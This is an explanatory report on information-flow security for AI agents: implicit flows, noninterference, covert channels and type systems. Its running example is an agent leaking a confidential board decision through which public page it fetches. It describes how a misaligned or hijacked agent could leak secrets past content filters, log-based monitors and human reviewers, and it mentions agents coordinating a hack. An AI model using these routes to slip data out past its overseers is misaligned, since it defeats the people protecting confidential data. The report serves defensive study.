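# Implicit information flows: what a misaligned AI agent could leak through its choice and timing of permitted actions

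## What is an implicit information flow, and how could an AI agent leak through one?

An implicit information flow is a leak in which an observer learns a secret by seeing which action a program took, even though nothing the program sent out contains any part of the secret. The term comes from information-flow security, a branch of computer security that studies where information goes after a program has legitimately read it. Researchers worked out the basic ideas in the 1970s for programs sharing a mainframe computer. The ideas also apply to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions such as opening files, searching the web and sending messages.

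Suppose a company gives an agent access to a confidential file that holds one secret bit, which is 1 if the board has decided to accept a takeover offer and 0 if it has decided to refuse. The company also allows the agent to fetch two harmless public web pages, A and B. The agent reads the file, then fetches page A if the bit is 1 and page B if it is 0. The file's text never leaves the company, but anyone who knows this rule and sees which page the agent fetched can tell what the board decided.

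The request leaks information about the file only because the agent's choice follows that rule. An agent that would fetch page A whatever the file contained reveals nothing by fetching it, yet its request looks identical on the network. A single request therefore doesn't show whether the choice depended on the file. An observer who doesn't know the rule at first may still work it out by comparing the agent's past choices with decisions that later became public.

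### The agent loop and its observers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes agents of this kind as running in a loop. The software around the model gives it a context made up of the developer's instructions, the user's task and the results of any earlier actions. The model returns either a text answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as "read file" or "fetch page" with particular arguments. The software decides whether to run the function. If it does, it adds the result to the context and passes the context back to the model. The part of the system that decides on the next tool call is called the planner.

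The takeover example takes two turns of this loop. In the first, the model requests the file, and the file's text enters its context. In the second, the model requests page A or page B with that text still in its context.

Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the model's inputs and outputs but can observe the effects of certain tool calls. For instance, a request to a public website may show up in the site's visitor statistics. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) similarly notes that sites commonly log every web address a visitor requests, so the request itself carries information to whoever reads the log.

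The OpenAI post concerns a direct form of exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of confidential data. An attacker tricks the model into requesting a web address containing private data, then reads the data from the server log. The user may not notice, since the request can happen in the background while the agent loads an image. OpenAI's defence relies on an index of the public web, compiled by a crawler with no access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address is already in the index, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to look for another site or the user sees a warning.

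This check is sensible for the attack it addresses, because an address invented to hold somebody's private data is unlikely to be in the index already. It does not prevent the leak in the takeover example, because page A and page B are both long-standing public pages and both pass. OpenAI's guarantee covers only data leaking through the address itself.

### Mistaken, hijacked and misaligned agents

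An agent might let a secret steer its choice of page for quite different reasons, and the reason affects which defences are relevant.

The agent may leak information by mistake. Costa and colleagues note that language models misread what users want and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. An agent that has just read that the takeover will go ahead might look up a page on merger law because the page seems relevant to its task. That choice reveals something about the takeover, but nobody intended it to, and an outsider would have to be attentive and lucky to profit from it.

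A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. In an example from the same paper, a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker. The leak serves the attacker's purpose rather than the agent's, and the attacker can cause it only by getting text into what the agent reads. A defender can therefore mark outside text as untrusted and forbid consequential actions once such text has entered the context. The threat model of Costa and colleagues treats the language model as trusted.

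A misaligned agent is one whose model pursues aims its operators did not intend, so it may choose its actions in order to leak information. A defender might find no planted instruction, because every document the agent read could be genuine. The leak also probably wouldn't look like a mistake, because an agent that wants to pass on the board's decision has reason to do so by fetching a page it could plausibly have fetched anyway. Unintended aims have already led to coordinated action. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI agents organised over several days on an unsanctioned message board. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra wants new science and minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to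 cheat on tests.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs a service program written by somebody else and has to give it private data. The service can harm the customer in two ways. It may do its job badly, in which case the wrong results at least provide evidence for a complaint. Or it may send the data to the service's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called the task of constraining the service so that it cannot leak the "confinement problem". A company that gives confidential files to an AI agent is in much the same position as Lampson's customer.

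In the obvious leaks on Lampson's list, the service remembers the data until its owner next calls it, writes the data to a file the owner can open, or sends the owner a message. Less obviously, the service can encode data in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would need more far-reaching measures. Of the leaks in the 1973 paper, the bill is most like the choice to fetch page A or page B. In both cases the system is supposed to let the output through, and the program leaks data by choosing among permitted values.

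Lampson described three kinds of channel through which information can escape. Storage channels use files and other stored data, including the locks that prevent two programs from using a file at once. Legitimate channels are intended outputs such as the bill. Covert channels are mechanisms "not intended for information transfer at all", such as system load. A service can vary its load on the machine, and another program running at the same time can detect the change in performance. This signal is noisy, but Lampson noted that information theory provides codes for sending a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero, though the data rate may be very low.

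The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, and it would be just as impractical for an agent, which needs tool calls to be useful. His alternative was "masking", in which the caller, rather than the confined program, determines what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, customers could compute the bill themselves from a published price list. In the takeover example, the user would have to name the page before the agent opened the file. Where masking would take too many resources and the customer can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead.

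### Labels, lattices and declassification

Lampson's note described the problem through examples. Three years later, Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* provided a general method for following information through a program. The model gives every file, variable or other container a security class, which later writers usually call a label. The simplest version has two labels, high for confidential data and low for data that the observer may see. Information may move between containers with the same label or from low to high, but not from high to low.

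Programs combine data, so the model also needs a rule for the label of a result. That rule is the join, written ⊔. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

- low ⊔ low = low
- low ⊔ high = high
- high ⊔ high = high

A public price multiplied by a secret discount is therefore secret. Labels can also be sets of categories, as in Denning's example of a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. A document that draws on someone's medical and financial records gets the label {medical, financial}, and its contents may flow only to places whose label includes both. Costa and colleagues use labels that list who may read a document, and the join of two labels is the intersection of their lists. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text derived from both.

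A set of labels with an order and a join of this kind, together with the matching greatest lower bound, is a lattice. The order can be partial: {medical} and {financial} are different, and neither is above the other. Denning derived the structure from the requirement that the rules be consistent. If a program may copy a to b and may copy b to c, then a rule against copying a to c would achieve nothing, so the permitted flows have to be transitive. The lattice also makes checking cheap. When a value depends on inputs x₁ to xₙ and goes to a destination y, the system does not have to compare each input with y separately. It needs one comparison, with ⊑ meaning "may flow to":

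label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ) ⊑ label(y)

A language model's context mixes everything the agent has read, and systems that apply labels to agents commonly treat it as a single combined source. In *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that persist from one query to the next, the context label combines the labels of all the information the planner has seen, and each later tool call must pass a check against that label. In the takeover example, the context starts low, becomes high when the file's text arrives, and stays high whatever the agent does afterwards.

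Labels can also record integrity, the counterpart of confidentiality, to control how far untrusted data may influence trusted decisions. Integrity labels help against hijacking because they mark any context that contains text from an untrusted source, but they don't help when all the text is genuine and the model itself is misaligned.

Some flows from high to low are intended. When the company announces the board's decision, someone with the authority to do so releases high information to the public. Security researchers call a deliberate, authorised release like this declassification. Most useful systems need a little of it. For example, a login screen cannot reject a wrong password without revealing that the stored password is something else.

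Costa and colleagues build a limited form of declassification into the labels. A separate model with no tools can read the sensitive text and answer a question about it in a fixed format, which the answer's label records. A policy can then treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text, because it can carry so little information. This is probably safe when the secret is a long email, but the takeover file contains only a yes-or-no answer, so a single answer could reveal all of it.

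### Explicit and implicit flow in two lines of code

The difference between the two kinds of flow is easiest to see in a program. Let h be a high variable that holds 0 or 1, and let l be a low variable that starts at 0. Here are two ways to move the secret from h to l:

```
l := h

if h then l := 1 else skip
```

The first line copies h into l, which is an explicit flow. The second line never copies h, but l still ends up equal to it. If h is 1, the program sets l to the constant 1. If h is 0, the program executes "skip", which does nothing, and l keeps its starting value of 0. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of research, uses a nearly identical program to introduce implicit flows.

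When h is 0, the program assigns nothing, so a monitor that inspects each assignment as it happens has nothing to inspect, yet an observer who finds l still at 0 learns h. Denning had already identified the main difficulty in guaranteeing security, which is that some of the operations that cause a flow never run. Denning defines an explicit flow as one that results from executing a statement that directly transfers information derived from its operands. An implicit flow results from executing, or not executing, such a statement when the value of some expression decides whether it runs. Denning's example is "if a = 0 then b := c". A run copies c into b, an explicit flow, only if a turns out to be 0, but every run has an implicit flow from a to b, because b can reveal something about a even when the assignment is skipped.

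Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, observed that all conditional structures generate implicit flows. Ordinary programs are full of them, and most are innocent because the condition is not secret or the result is not public. In an agent practically every action is conditional, since the model selects each tool call on the basis of the whole context. The takeover example in the same notation is:

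```
if h then fetch(page A) else fetch(page B)
```

Replacing the second fetch with "skip" would leak the bit just as well to an observer who knows when to expect a request and sees that none has come. The order of actions can also leak it. If an agent fetches both pages in every run but starts with page A only when the bit is 1, anyone who sees the sequence can learn the bit. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee restricts only direct flows of data, so an adversary who can see the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions.

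### Why access control and content filters miss the leak

Access control determines who may open what. In the takeover example, it allows the agent to read the file and to fetch the page, but it has no rule about the connection between the two actions. Sabelfeld and Myers note that, in general, access checks restrict the release of information but not its propagation afterwards. Granting access only to programs that will not misuse what they read would require knowing how information flows inside them, and access control does not provide that knowledge.

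One stricter form of access control does stop the leak. Denning describes systems from the early 1970s in which each running process has a clearance, and may read only from objects at or below that clearance and write only to objects at or above it. Information can then only stay level or move up, so the rule blocks both explicit and implicit leaks without anyone having to examine the program. But it also stops the process from writing to a low object when the output has nothing to do with the secret. An agent cleared to read the takeover file could not fetch any public page, even if its choice of page did not depend on the file.

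Content filters scan what the agent sends out. A filter may search for the file's text, similar phrases, or suspicious strings of characters in a web address. Better filters may also catch copies that the agent has paraphrased or encoded, which are still explicit flows because the output contains the secret in some form. But the request for page A contains only that page's address, which thousands of other visitors also send, so no improvement in scanning will find the board's decision in it.

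Both mechanisms examine only what happened in one run, but whether the agent leaked also depends on what it would have done if the file had held the other bit. Sabelfeld and Myers therefore treat confidentiality as a property of all of a program's possible executions taken together. Noninterference, the field's standard for the absence of leaks, is an exact condition based on this idea.

### Covert channels, and where implicit flows belong

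Choosing which action to take is one of several ways an agent can signal without sending content. Sabelfeld and Myers define a covert channel as one that exploits a mechanism not primarily meant to transfer information. They list six categories, each with a plausible counterpart in an agent.

| Channel | How a program signals | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit flow | Through its control structure | Fetch page A or page B |
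| Termination | By finishing or failing to finish | Complete the task, or carry on until it reaches its step limit |
| Timing | By when an action occurs | Fetch the same page at once or after a pause |
| Probabilistic | By changing the odds of visible results | Fetch page A somewhat more often, over many runs, when the bit is 1 |
| Resource exhaustion | By using up something finite and shared | Use up a request quota, so that another user's request fails |
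| Power | By how much electricity the computer draws | Reason at greater length on hardware whose power use someone can measure |

Which of these matters depends on who is watching. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of smart cards, where power consumption is a serious concern because the card draws its electricity from a terminal that may belong to an attacker. Few outsiders could measure the power used by an agent in a large data centre. The owner of page A's website sees requests for page A and when they arrive. Someone who monitors the company's network may see requests to every site, and a user who shares the agent's quota sees only that the quota has run out. A claim that an agent does not leak therefore has to specify what the observer can see. Costa and colleagues, for instance, exclude timing and the length of network packets from their model.

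AI developers are concerned about routes of this general sort. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the containment around its own training systems, and the findings it published in *Securing our frontier model training environment* in October 2026 included communication across isolated tasks.

Writers disagree about whether implicit flows are covert channels. Sabelfeld and Myers count them as such. Denning defined implicit flows and set out to control them, but explicitly excluded covert channels such as system load. Denning and Denning distinguished the two more sharply. They wrote that a compiler can check implicit flows because the information ends up in a stored value that has a label. They said their method could not cover running time, power consumption, noise and electromagnetic radiation, which connect the computer to the outside world by physical means.

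The Dennings' division is more useful for agents, so this report uses it from here on. It is more useful because an operator can list which actions an agent may take and in what order, but would struggle to list everything that affects how long the agent pauses or how heavily it loads a server. Under this division, a secret leaks through an implicit flow if it determines which permitted action the agent takes or the order of its actions, and through a covert channel if it shows only in the delay before an action or the load on a shared machine.

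## What does noninterference promise, and to whom?

A system satisfies noninterference if changing only its high inputs never changes what the observer sees. If the agent in the takeover example met this condition, nobody could learn anything about the board's decision by watching which pages the agent fetched, even if they knew exactly how it worked. Researchers have written several exact versions of the condition, because programs can hang, run slowly or act at random.

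### Deleting the high user's commands

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the term "noninterference". Most earlier work had described security through access rules, which are a mechanism. Goguen and Meseguer wanted to state the policy separately, so that one could check whether a given system satisfies it. They describe the system as a state machine. Users give it commands, which may change its state, and an output function determines what each user sees in each state.

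Take any history w, meaning a list of commands with the name of the user who gave each one. Let see(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has run through w from its initial state. Let purge(w, G) be the same history with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with user u if, for every history w:

see(w, u) = see(purge(w, G), u)

So u sees exactly what u would have seen if the group had never used the machine. This condition is strict. In one of the paper's examples, the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file must not interfere with u, and the file does not exist at the start. The machine must always report to u that the file does not exist, whatever those commands have done. A "permission denied" message that appeared only once the file existed would break the condition.

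In the takeover example, the machine is the agent with its tools. The high user is the company secretary, who records the board's decision in the file, and the low user is anyone who can see the agent's requests. Suppose the file holds 0 until the secretary changes it.

| History | What the observer sees | After deleting the secretary's command |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary records 1, employee starts the agent | Page A | Page B |
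| Secretary records 0, employee starts the agent | Page B | Page B |

The second history passes, but the definition covers every history, so the first is enough to show that the agent interferes.

A definition that tests for leaks by deleting high users' commands protects only the information those users put in. *Security Models and Information Flow* (McLean, 1990) gives the example of a system that turns a low-level seed into a secret cryptographic key. The system could send every key to a low user and still satisfy the definition, because there is no high command to delete. Similarly, an agent could work out from public filings alone that a company was a good takeover target, a conclusion its employer regarded as confidential. The agent could then reveal it without violating the definition. McLean's remedy is to count the program that does the analysis as a high input. For an agent, the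 operator would have to label the instructions that led to the conclusion as high.

### Comparing two runs

For programs that start with some data and produce a result, researchers usually compare two runs instead of deleting commands. Sabelfeld and Myers divide a program's starting state into a high part and a low part. Two states are low-equivalent, written s₁ =L s₂, if their low parts are equal. A program C is secure if, for all starting states s₁ and s₂:

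if s₁ =L s₂, then C(s₁) ≈L C(s₂)

The symbol ≈L means that the observer cannot tell the two results apart. In the simplest version, the low parts of the results must be equal.

In the takeover example, suppose both runs start with the same task and public information, but the file holds 1 in one run and 0 in the other. The starting states are low-equivalent, but one run fetches page A and the other page B, so the agent does not satisfy noninterference. An agent that always fetched both pages in the same order would satisfy it. That agent could still write a confidential report that depended on the decision, because the definition does not restrict high results.

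The definition concerns what a program does, whatever its code looks like. This agent passes too, although a type system that checks the code might reject it:

```
if h then fetch(page A) else fetch(page A)
```

The simplest version of noninterference compares only final results, which suits a calculation better than an agent. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a program that copies a secret into a low variable by branching, then overwrites the variable with a constant. The program counts as secure because the final value is always the same. An agent cannot overwrite a web request, because the site has already logged it. For an agent, the low result therefore has to include the whole sequence of visible actions. Some agent systems guarantee only explicit secrecy, a weaker property that does not cover what is leaked by which branch the agent took.

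### Runs that hang or take longer

Two runs may have the same visible actions and still differ in whether they finish or how long they take. The three standard versions of the definition treat these differences differently:

| Version of noninterference | What must match in the two runs | An agent that passes but still leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Termination-insensitive | Visible actions, if both runs finish | Fetches page A when the bit is 0, and loops forever without fetching anything when it is 1 |
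| Termination-sensitive | Visible actions, and whether the run finishes | Always fetches page A, but pauses first when the bit is 1 |
| Timing-sensitive | Visible actions, whether the run finishes, and the number of steps | Takes the same number of steps, but chooses steps that run more slowly when the bit is 1 |

Most practical systems guarantee only termination-insensitive noninterference. This is reasonable for a program that runs once, because whether it hangs or finishes reveals little, but it is less reasonable for agents, which often get to try again.

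*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies this problem in CaMeL, an agent system in which a model writes code and an interpreter checks the code's data flows as it runs. Whether the interpreter stops a run for a policy violation can depend on a secret, which reveals one bit. A termination-insensitive guarantee allows that leak. But the interpreter sits inside an ordinary retry loop that does not track labels, so an attacker can extract the whole secret one bit at a time through repeated attempts. A per-run guarantee therefore gives little protection unless the operator also controls the number of runs.

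Stopping an agent just before it leaks therefore isn't always safe, because an attacker may learn something from the shutdown itself. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) makes this point about privacy policies in general.

Timing differences can also reveal a secret to an observer who has no clock. Sabelfeld and Myers give an example with two threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. One thread writes to a low variable, but first does a long calculation if a secret is 1. The other thread writes a different value to the same variable. Under many schedulers, the long calculation makes the first thread write last, so the variable's final value reveals the secret. Two agents that post to a shared log could leak in the same way through the order of their entries. Even if outsiders cannot measure delays, an operator may therefore still have to worry about them inside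 a system of several agents.

### Agents that sample their actions

Language models usually choose their output by sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random. The same agent with the same context may therefore fetch page A in one run and page B in another. Even an agent that ignored the file and chose by a fair coin flip could fetch different pages in two runs, so it would wrongly fail the two-run definition.

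A "possibilistic" condition allows for randomness by comparing sets of possible results. Under it, an agent is secure if every sequence of visible actions that is possible with one secret is also possible with any other. McLean shows that such a condition can guarantee little. A system that prints either a high user's previous input or a random string satisfies generalised noninterference, a well-known condition of this type, because any string that appears could have been the random one. But a reader who sees a meaningful sentence will infer that it was the user's input. The condition would be weaker still for language models, which typically give almost every output some small probability, so the sets of possible results would nearly always be the same for every secret.

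*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a related weakness. A specification might let a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without fixing how it chooses. This specification is secure in the possibilistic sense because the possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. But a programmer could satisfy it by building a system that always outputs the secret bit.

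An agent that samples its actions needs probabilistic noninterference, which compares how likely the results are. For every low input l, every pair of secrets h and h′, and every sequence a of visible actions:

P(a | l, h) = P(a | l, h′)

The agent that flips a fair coin passes. An agent fails if it fetches page A with probability 0.6 when the bit is 1 and 0.5 when the bit is 0, even though it could fetch either page in both cases. Measuring how many bits such a bias carries requires a separate calculation.

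Exact equality is hard to achieve for a neural network that has the secret in its context, since almost any change to the context is likely to shift the probabilities a little. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the condition for tool-using agents with a margin δ. For every pair of secrets and every context, the distributions of outgoing events under the two secrets must be at most δ apart. The paper's analysis uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The biased agent's two distributions are ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 apart, so the agent would pass with a margin of 0.1 and fail with any smaller margin.

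Their comparison includes the exact contents of each event and the order in which events occur, so it covers paraphrased and encoded copies of a secret as well as the choice of page. Li and colleagues use the condition only as a standard for comparison and do not claim that their own defence meets it. Because the condition covers every context, an agent that leaked in even one context would fail it.

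Randomness and hanging can also occur together. Garby and colleagues first compared the probabilities of the results given that the run finishes, but concluded that this was the wrong definition. In their final version, each secret gives a list of probabilities for the visible results, which may add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. Two lists are compatible if some list that adds up to at most 1 is at least as large as both of them for every result. This is true exactly when the larger of the two probabilities for each result, summed over all results, is at most 1.

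| | Page A | Page B | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bit is 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The larger values add up to 1, so this agent passes even though it favours page A when the bit is 1. The agent with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 always finishes, and its larger values add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it fails.

Garby and colleagues proved that the distance between two compatible lists is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the table, both are 0.1. If every run finishes, the condition becomes exact equality again. They also gave a computer-checked proof that every program in their language for writing agents satisfies the condition. This proof does not depend on which responses the model favours, which matters because a misaligned agent's model may favour responses that leak.

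### Why one log cannot establish noninterference

An auditor can check whether an agent obeyed some rules by reading a complete log of its run. Clarkson and Schneider give the example "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file". They call the record of one execution a trace, and a rule that an auditor can check on each trace separately is a trace property.

Noninterference is a property of the whole set of traces a system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of property a hyperproperty, and they credit McLean with first formalising security policies as properties of sets of traces.

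Two agents show why the distinction matters:

| | Log when the file holds 1 | Log when the file holds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | Read file, fetch page A | Read file, fetch page B |
| Agent Y | Read file, fetch page A | Read file, fetch page A |

When the file holds 1, the two logs are identical, but only agent X leaks. Any method that uses only that log must give both agents the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. More detailed logging of the agents' actions would not help, because both agents did the same thing.

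A log from a day when the file held 0 would distinguish the two agents, if everything else was the same. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a program that monitors a hyperproperty therefore has to store the traces it has seen and keep checking the growing collection. If the agents sample, even a pair of logs proves nothing, since X and Y might both have chosen at random. Li and colleagues note that no finite sample can prove that two distributions differ, although a large one can make it very likely.

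In old logs, two things can also be correlated without one causing the other. Suppose a generous offer makes the board more likely to accept, and public news of the offer makes the agent more likely to fetch page A. Over many deals, fetching page A will then be correlated with acceptance even if the agent has ignored every confidential file. McLean argues that a security breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one. The two-run definition excludes such correlations by holding the public information fixed and changing only the secret. Noninterference guarantees only that the agent's behaviour adds nothing to what the news reveals, so an observer may still guess the board's decision from the news.

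A verifier with a complete description of the system can analyse two copies side by side with different secrets and compare their outputs. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes this method, called self-composition, as the simple way to check noninterference. Self-composition is hard to apply to an agent because the description would have to include how the model chooses its actions, which the code of the agent's tools does not show.

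The alternative is to enforce a stricter trace property, such as the rule against network writes after file reads. A monitor could enforce this rule by checking each run separately. But like the clearances of the early 1970s, the rule would stop agent Y as well as agent X.

### Allowing information through a reviewer

A company may want some information to leave, but only after a person has checked it. Suppose an agent that has read the takeover file can send proposed web requests to a reviewer, and the reviewer can release them. With an arrow for "may interfere with", the policy is:

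- agent → reviewer
- reviewer → web
- no arrow from agent to web

Such a policy is intransitive, because permitting two steps does not permit the direct route. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains why Goguen and Meseguer's original definition cannot express such a policy, although they suggested in 1982 that it could. The definition requires the web to look the same when all the agent's commands are deleted, which would forbid even a request that the reviewer had approved. Adding an arrow from agent to web would let the agent bypass the reviewer.

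Rushby's solution, which he credits to Haigh and Young, is to delete fewer commands. A command from the agent stays in the history if the reviewer acts at some point after it. If the reviewer does not, the definition deletes the command, and the web must look as though the agent had never given it. The order matters:

| History | The agent's command | What the web may show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes page A, reviewer approves | Stays | Effects of the proposal |
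| Agent proposes page A, reviewer does nothing | Deleted | No trace of the proposal |
| Reviewer approves an earlier request, agent then proposes page A | Deleted | No trace of the proposal |

With more parties, a command stays if a chain of later actions leads from it to the observer and each action follows a permitted arrow. When the arrows are transitive, this definition gives the same results as the original.

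Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit. The header goes through a bypass unencrypted, because the network has to read the address. The policy ensures that nothing gets out by any other route, but Rushby notes that what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem.

The same problem arises with the reviewer. If the agent proposes page A because the board has accepted the offer, the reviewer will see a request for a harmless public page and will probably approve it. The system then satisfies the policy even though the board's decision has leaked. Intransitive noninterference guarantees only that the information went through the reviewer, not that the reviewer recognised it. The definition also lets one approval cover commands the reviewer never looked at, because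 all the agent's earlier commands stay in the history once the reviewer has acted.

### What the observer model leaves out

All these definitions compare what the observer sees, so someone has to decide what that includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains everything the system tells its users. They add that users can presumably get information in other ways, but they do not try to describe these, and a proof of noninterference does not cover them.

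Sabelfeld and Myers describe a program that branches on a secret. Both branches execute the same number of instructions, so the program passes a timing-sensitive test that counts steps. But one branch reads a value that the program needs again at the end. The processor keeps recently used values in a small, fast memory called a cache, so the program is likely to finish sooner if it took that branch. Someone who measures the actual running time could therefore learn the secret, even though the program is secure under a model that counts only steps.

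Definitions written for agents have similar gaps. The condition that Li and colleagues use records outgoing events in order but not their times, so an agent could satisfy it and still vary the delay before each event. One could add the time of each event to the record, just as McLean's model can count any use of system resources that a low user can detect. The operator would then have to show that the times do not depend on the secret either, which is harder than showing this for a list of requests.

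The model also has to specify which observers can compare what they see. Suppose an agent fetches one page from each of two websites, and each site has a red page and a blue page. On the first site it chooses a colour at random. On the second it chooses the same colour if the board accepted the offer and the other colour if the board refused. Each site's owner sees red or blue with equal probability whatever the board decided, so the agent satisfies probabilistic noninterference towards either owner alone. But if the owners compare their logs, or if someone monitoring the company's network sees both requests, the two colours together reveal the decision with certainty.

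## How does an information-flow type system stop leaks through branching?

An information-flow type system prevents these leaks by rejecting any program in which a secret could decide whether a low output happens. A type system is a set of rules that a compiler applies to a program's text before the program runs. An ordinary one might reject a program that multiplies a number by a name. An information-flow type system adds labels to the types, so the compiler can reject programs that might let high data affect low data. The compiler has the whole text, so it can check even the branches that a particular run skips, which would leave no trace in that run's log.

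Denning and Denning worked out the checks in 1977, but they gave only intuitive arguments that a program passing them was secure. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned the checks into typing rules and proved that every program the rules accept satisfies noninterference.

### The typing rules

Sabelfeld and Myers give an equivalent version of the rules that uses a program-counter (pc) label, named after the processor's record of its position in the program. The label records the secrecy of the data that decided whether the current instruction would run. It is low at the start of the program, becomes high inside a branch on a secret, and returns to its earlier value when the branch ends.

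An expression's label is the join of the labels of the variables in it, and a constant is low. For commands, "pc ⊢ c" means that command c passes the check when the program-counter label is pc:

| Command | It passes with label pc if |
|---|---|
| skip | Always |
| x := e | label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x) |
| c₁; c₂ | pc ⊢ c₁ and pc ⊢ c₂ |
| if e then c₁ else c₂ | label(e) ⊔ pc ⊢ c₁ and label(e) ⊔ pc ⊢ c₂ |
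| while e do c | label(e) ⊔ pc ⊢ c |
| fetch(e) | label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ low |

The last rule comes from *From Dynamic to Static and Back* (Sabelfeld and Russo, 2009), where it covers any public output.

The assignment rule requires both the label of e and pc to be no higher than the label of x. The first check rules out explicit flows, and the second rules out implicit flows. The rules for "if" and "while" only raise pc for the commands inside. When branches are nested, the inner commands get a pc that joins the labels of both conditions, so a low condition inside a high branch does not lower pc.

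Volpano and colleagues gave each command a type instead of using a separate pc. The type carries a label and guarantees that the command assigns only to variables with that label or a higher one. A conditional passes if the compiler can give its condition and both branches the same label. The compiler may raise the condition's label, because treating low data as high is safe. It may also lower a branch's label, because a branch that writes only to high variables also meets the weaker guarantee. But if the condition is high and a branch writes to a low variable, the compiler can't lower the condition's label or raise the branch's, so it rejects the program.

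### Checking three programs

Let h and k be high variables and l a low one. The first program is the explicit leak, l := h. The second is the takeover example:

```
if h then fetch(page A) else fetch(page B)
```

The third branches on the secret but stores the result in a high variable, then fetches a page:

```
if h then k := 1 else k := 0
fetch(page A)
```

| Program | Line | pc | Check | Result |
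|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | l := h | low | high ⊔ low ⊑ low | Fails |
| Second | if h | low | Check both branches with pc = high | |
| | fetch(page A) | high | low ⊔ high ⊑ low | Fails |
| | fetch(page B) | high | low ⊔ high ⊑ low | Fails |
| Third | if h | low | Check both branches with pc = high | |
| | k := 1 | high | low ⊔ high ⊑ high | Passes |
| | k := 0 | high | low ⊔ high ⊑ high | Passes |
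| | fetch(page A) | low | low ⊔ low ⊑ low | Passes |

In the second program both addresses are constants with a low label, so a check on the content of the requests would find nothing wrong. The requests fail only because pc is high. Storing the choice in a variable first does not get round the rules:

```
if h then p := page A else p := page B
fetch(p)
```

If p is low, the two assignments fail. If p is high, the assignments pass but the fetch fails.

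The last line of the third program passes the type check because the program reaches it whatever the value of h, so reaching it reveals nothing about h. The clearance systems of the early 1970s would have blocked this request.

### Why accepted programs do not leak

Suppose a program passes the check. Start it twice, with the same values in the low variables but different values in the high ones. Volpano and colleagues proved that if both runs finish, the low variables are equal at the end. Their proof relies on two lemmas:

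- **Simple Security:** a low expression reads only low variables.
- **Confinement:** a command that passes with pc high assigns only to high variables.

The proof then handles each kind of command by induction, assuming the result holds for the shorter executions that make up a longer one.

- **Assignment.** If the variable is low, the expression must be low too, so by Simple Security both runs calculate the same value. If the variable is high, no low variable changes.
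- **Sequence.** The first command leaves the low variables equal, so the second starts with them equal.
- **Branch on a low condition.** Both runs find the same value for the condition and take the same branch, which leaves the low variables equal.
- **Branch on a high condition.** The runs may take different branches. Both branches passed with pc high, so by Confinement neither assigns to a low variable. Each run leaves its branch with the low variables it had on entry, and those were equal.
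- **Loop.** With a low condition, both runs go round the loop the same number of times. With a high condition, one run might go round three times and the other three hundred, but the body never changes a low variable.

Web requests fit the same argument if one treats the list of requests so far as a low variable that each fetch makes longer.

Some earlier researchers tried to prove Denning's checks correct by attaching a label to every value as the program ran, updating the labels by Denning's own rules, and showing that the compile-time check agreed with the labels. Volpano and colleagues objected that this doesn't show that the rules for updating labels are right. Their own theorem concerns only the values of variables in an ordinary run, where values carry no labels.

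This approach also allows some programs that look unsafe. For example, the two branches of a conditional on a secret may each create a temporary low variable, set to 1 in one branch and 0 in the other, which is an implicit flow from high to low. But the variable disappears when the branch ends, and Confinement prevents any command in the branch from copying it to a low variable that outlasts the branch.

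### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers a small language with no randomness, exceptions or parallel threads, and it compares only the final values of runs that finish. The rules accept this program, for example:

```
fetch(page A)
while h do skip
fetch(page B)
```

Both requests have a low pc and the loop does nothing, so the type system accepts every line, but the agent never fetches page B when the bit is 1. For programs with outputs, Sabelfeld and Russo prove only that either the two runs produce the same list of outputs or one run's list is the beginning of the other's.

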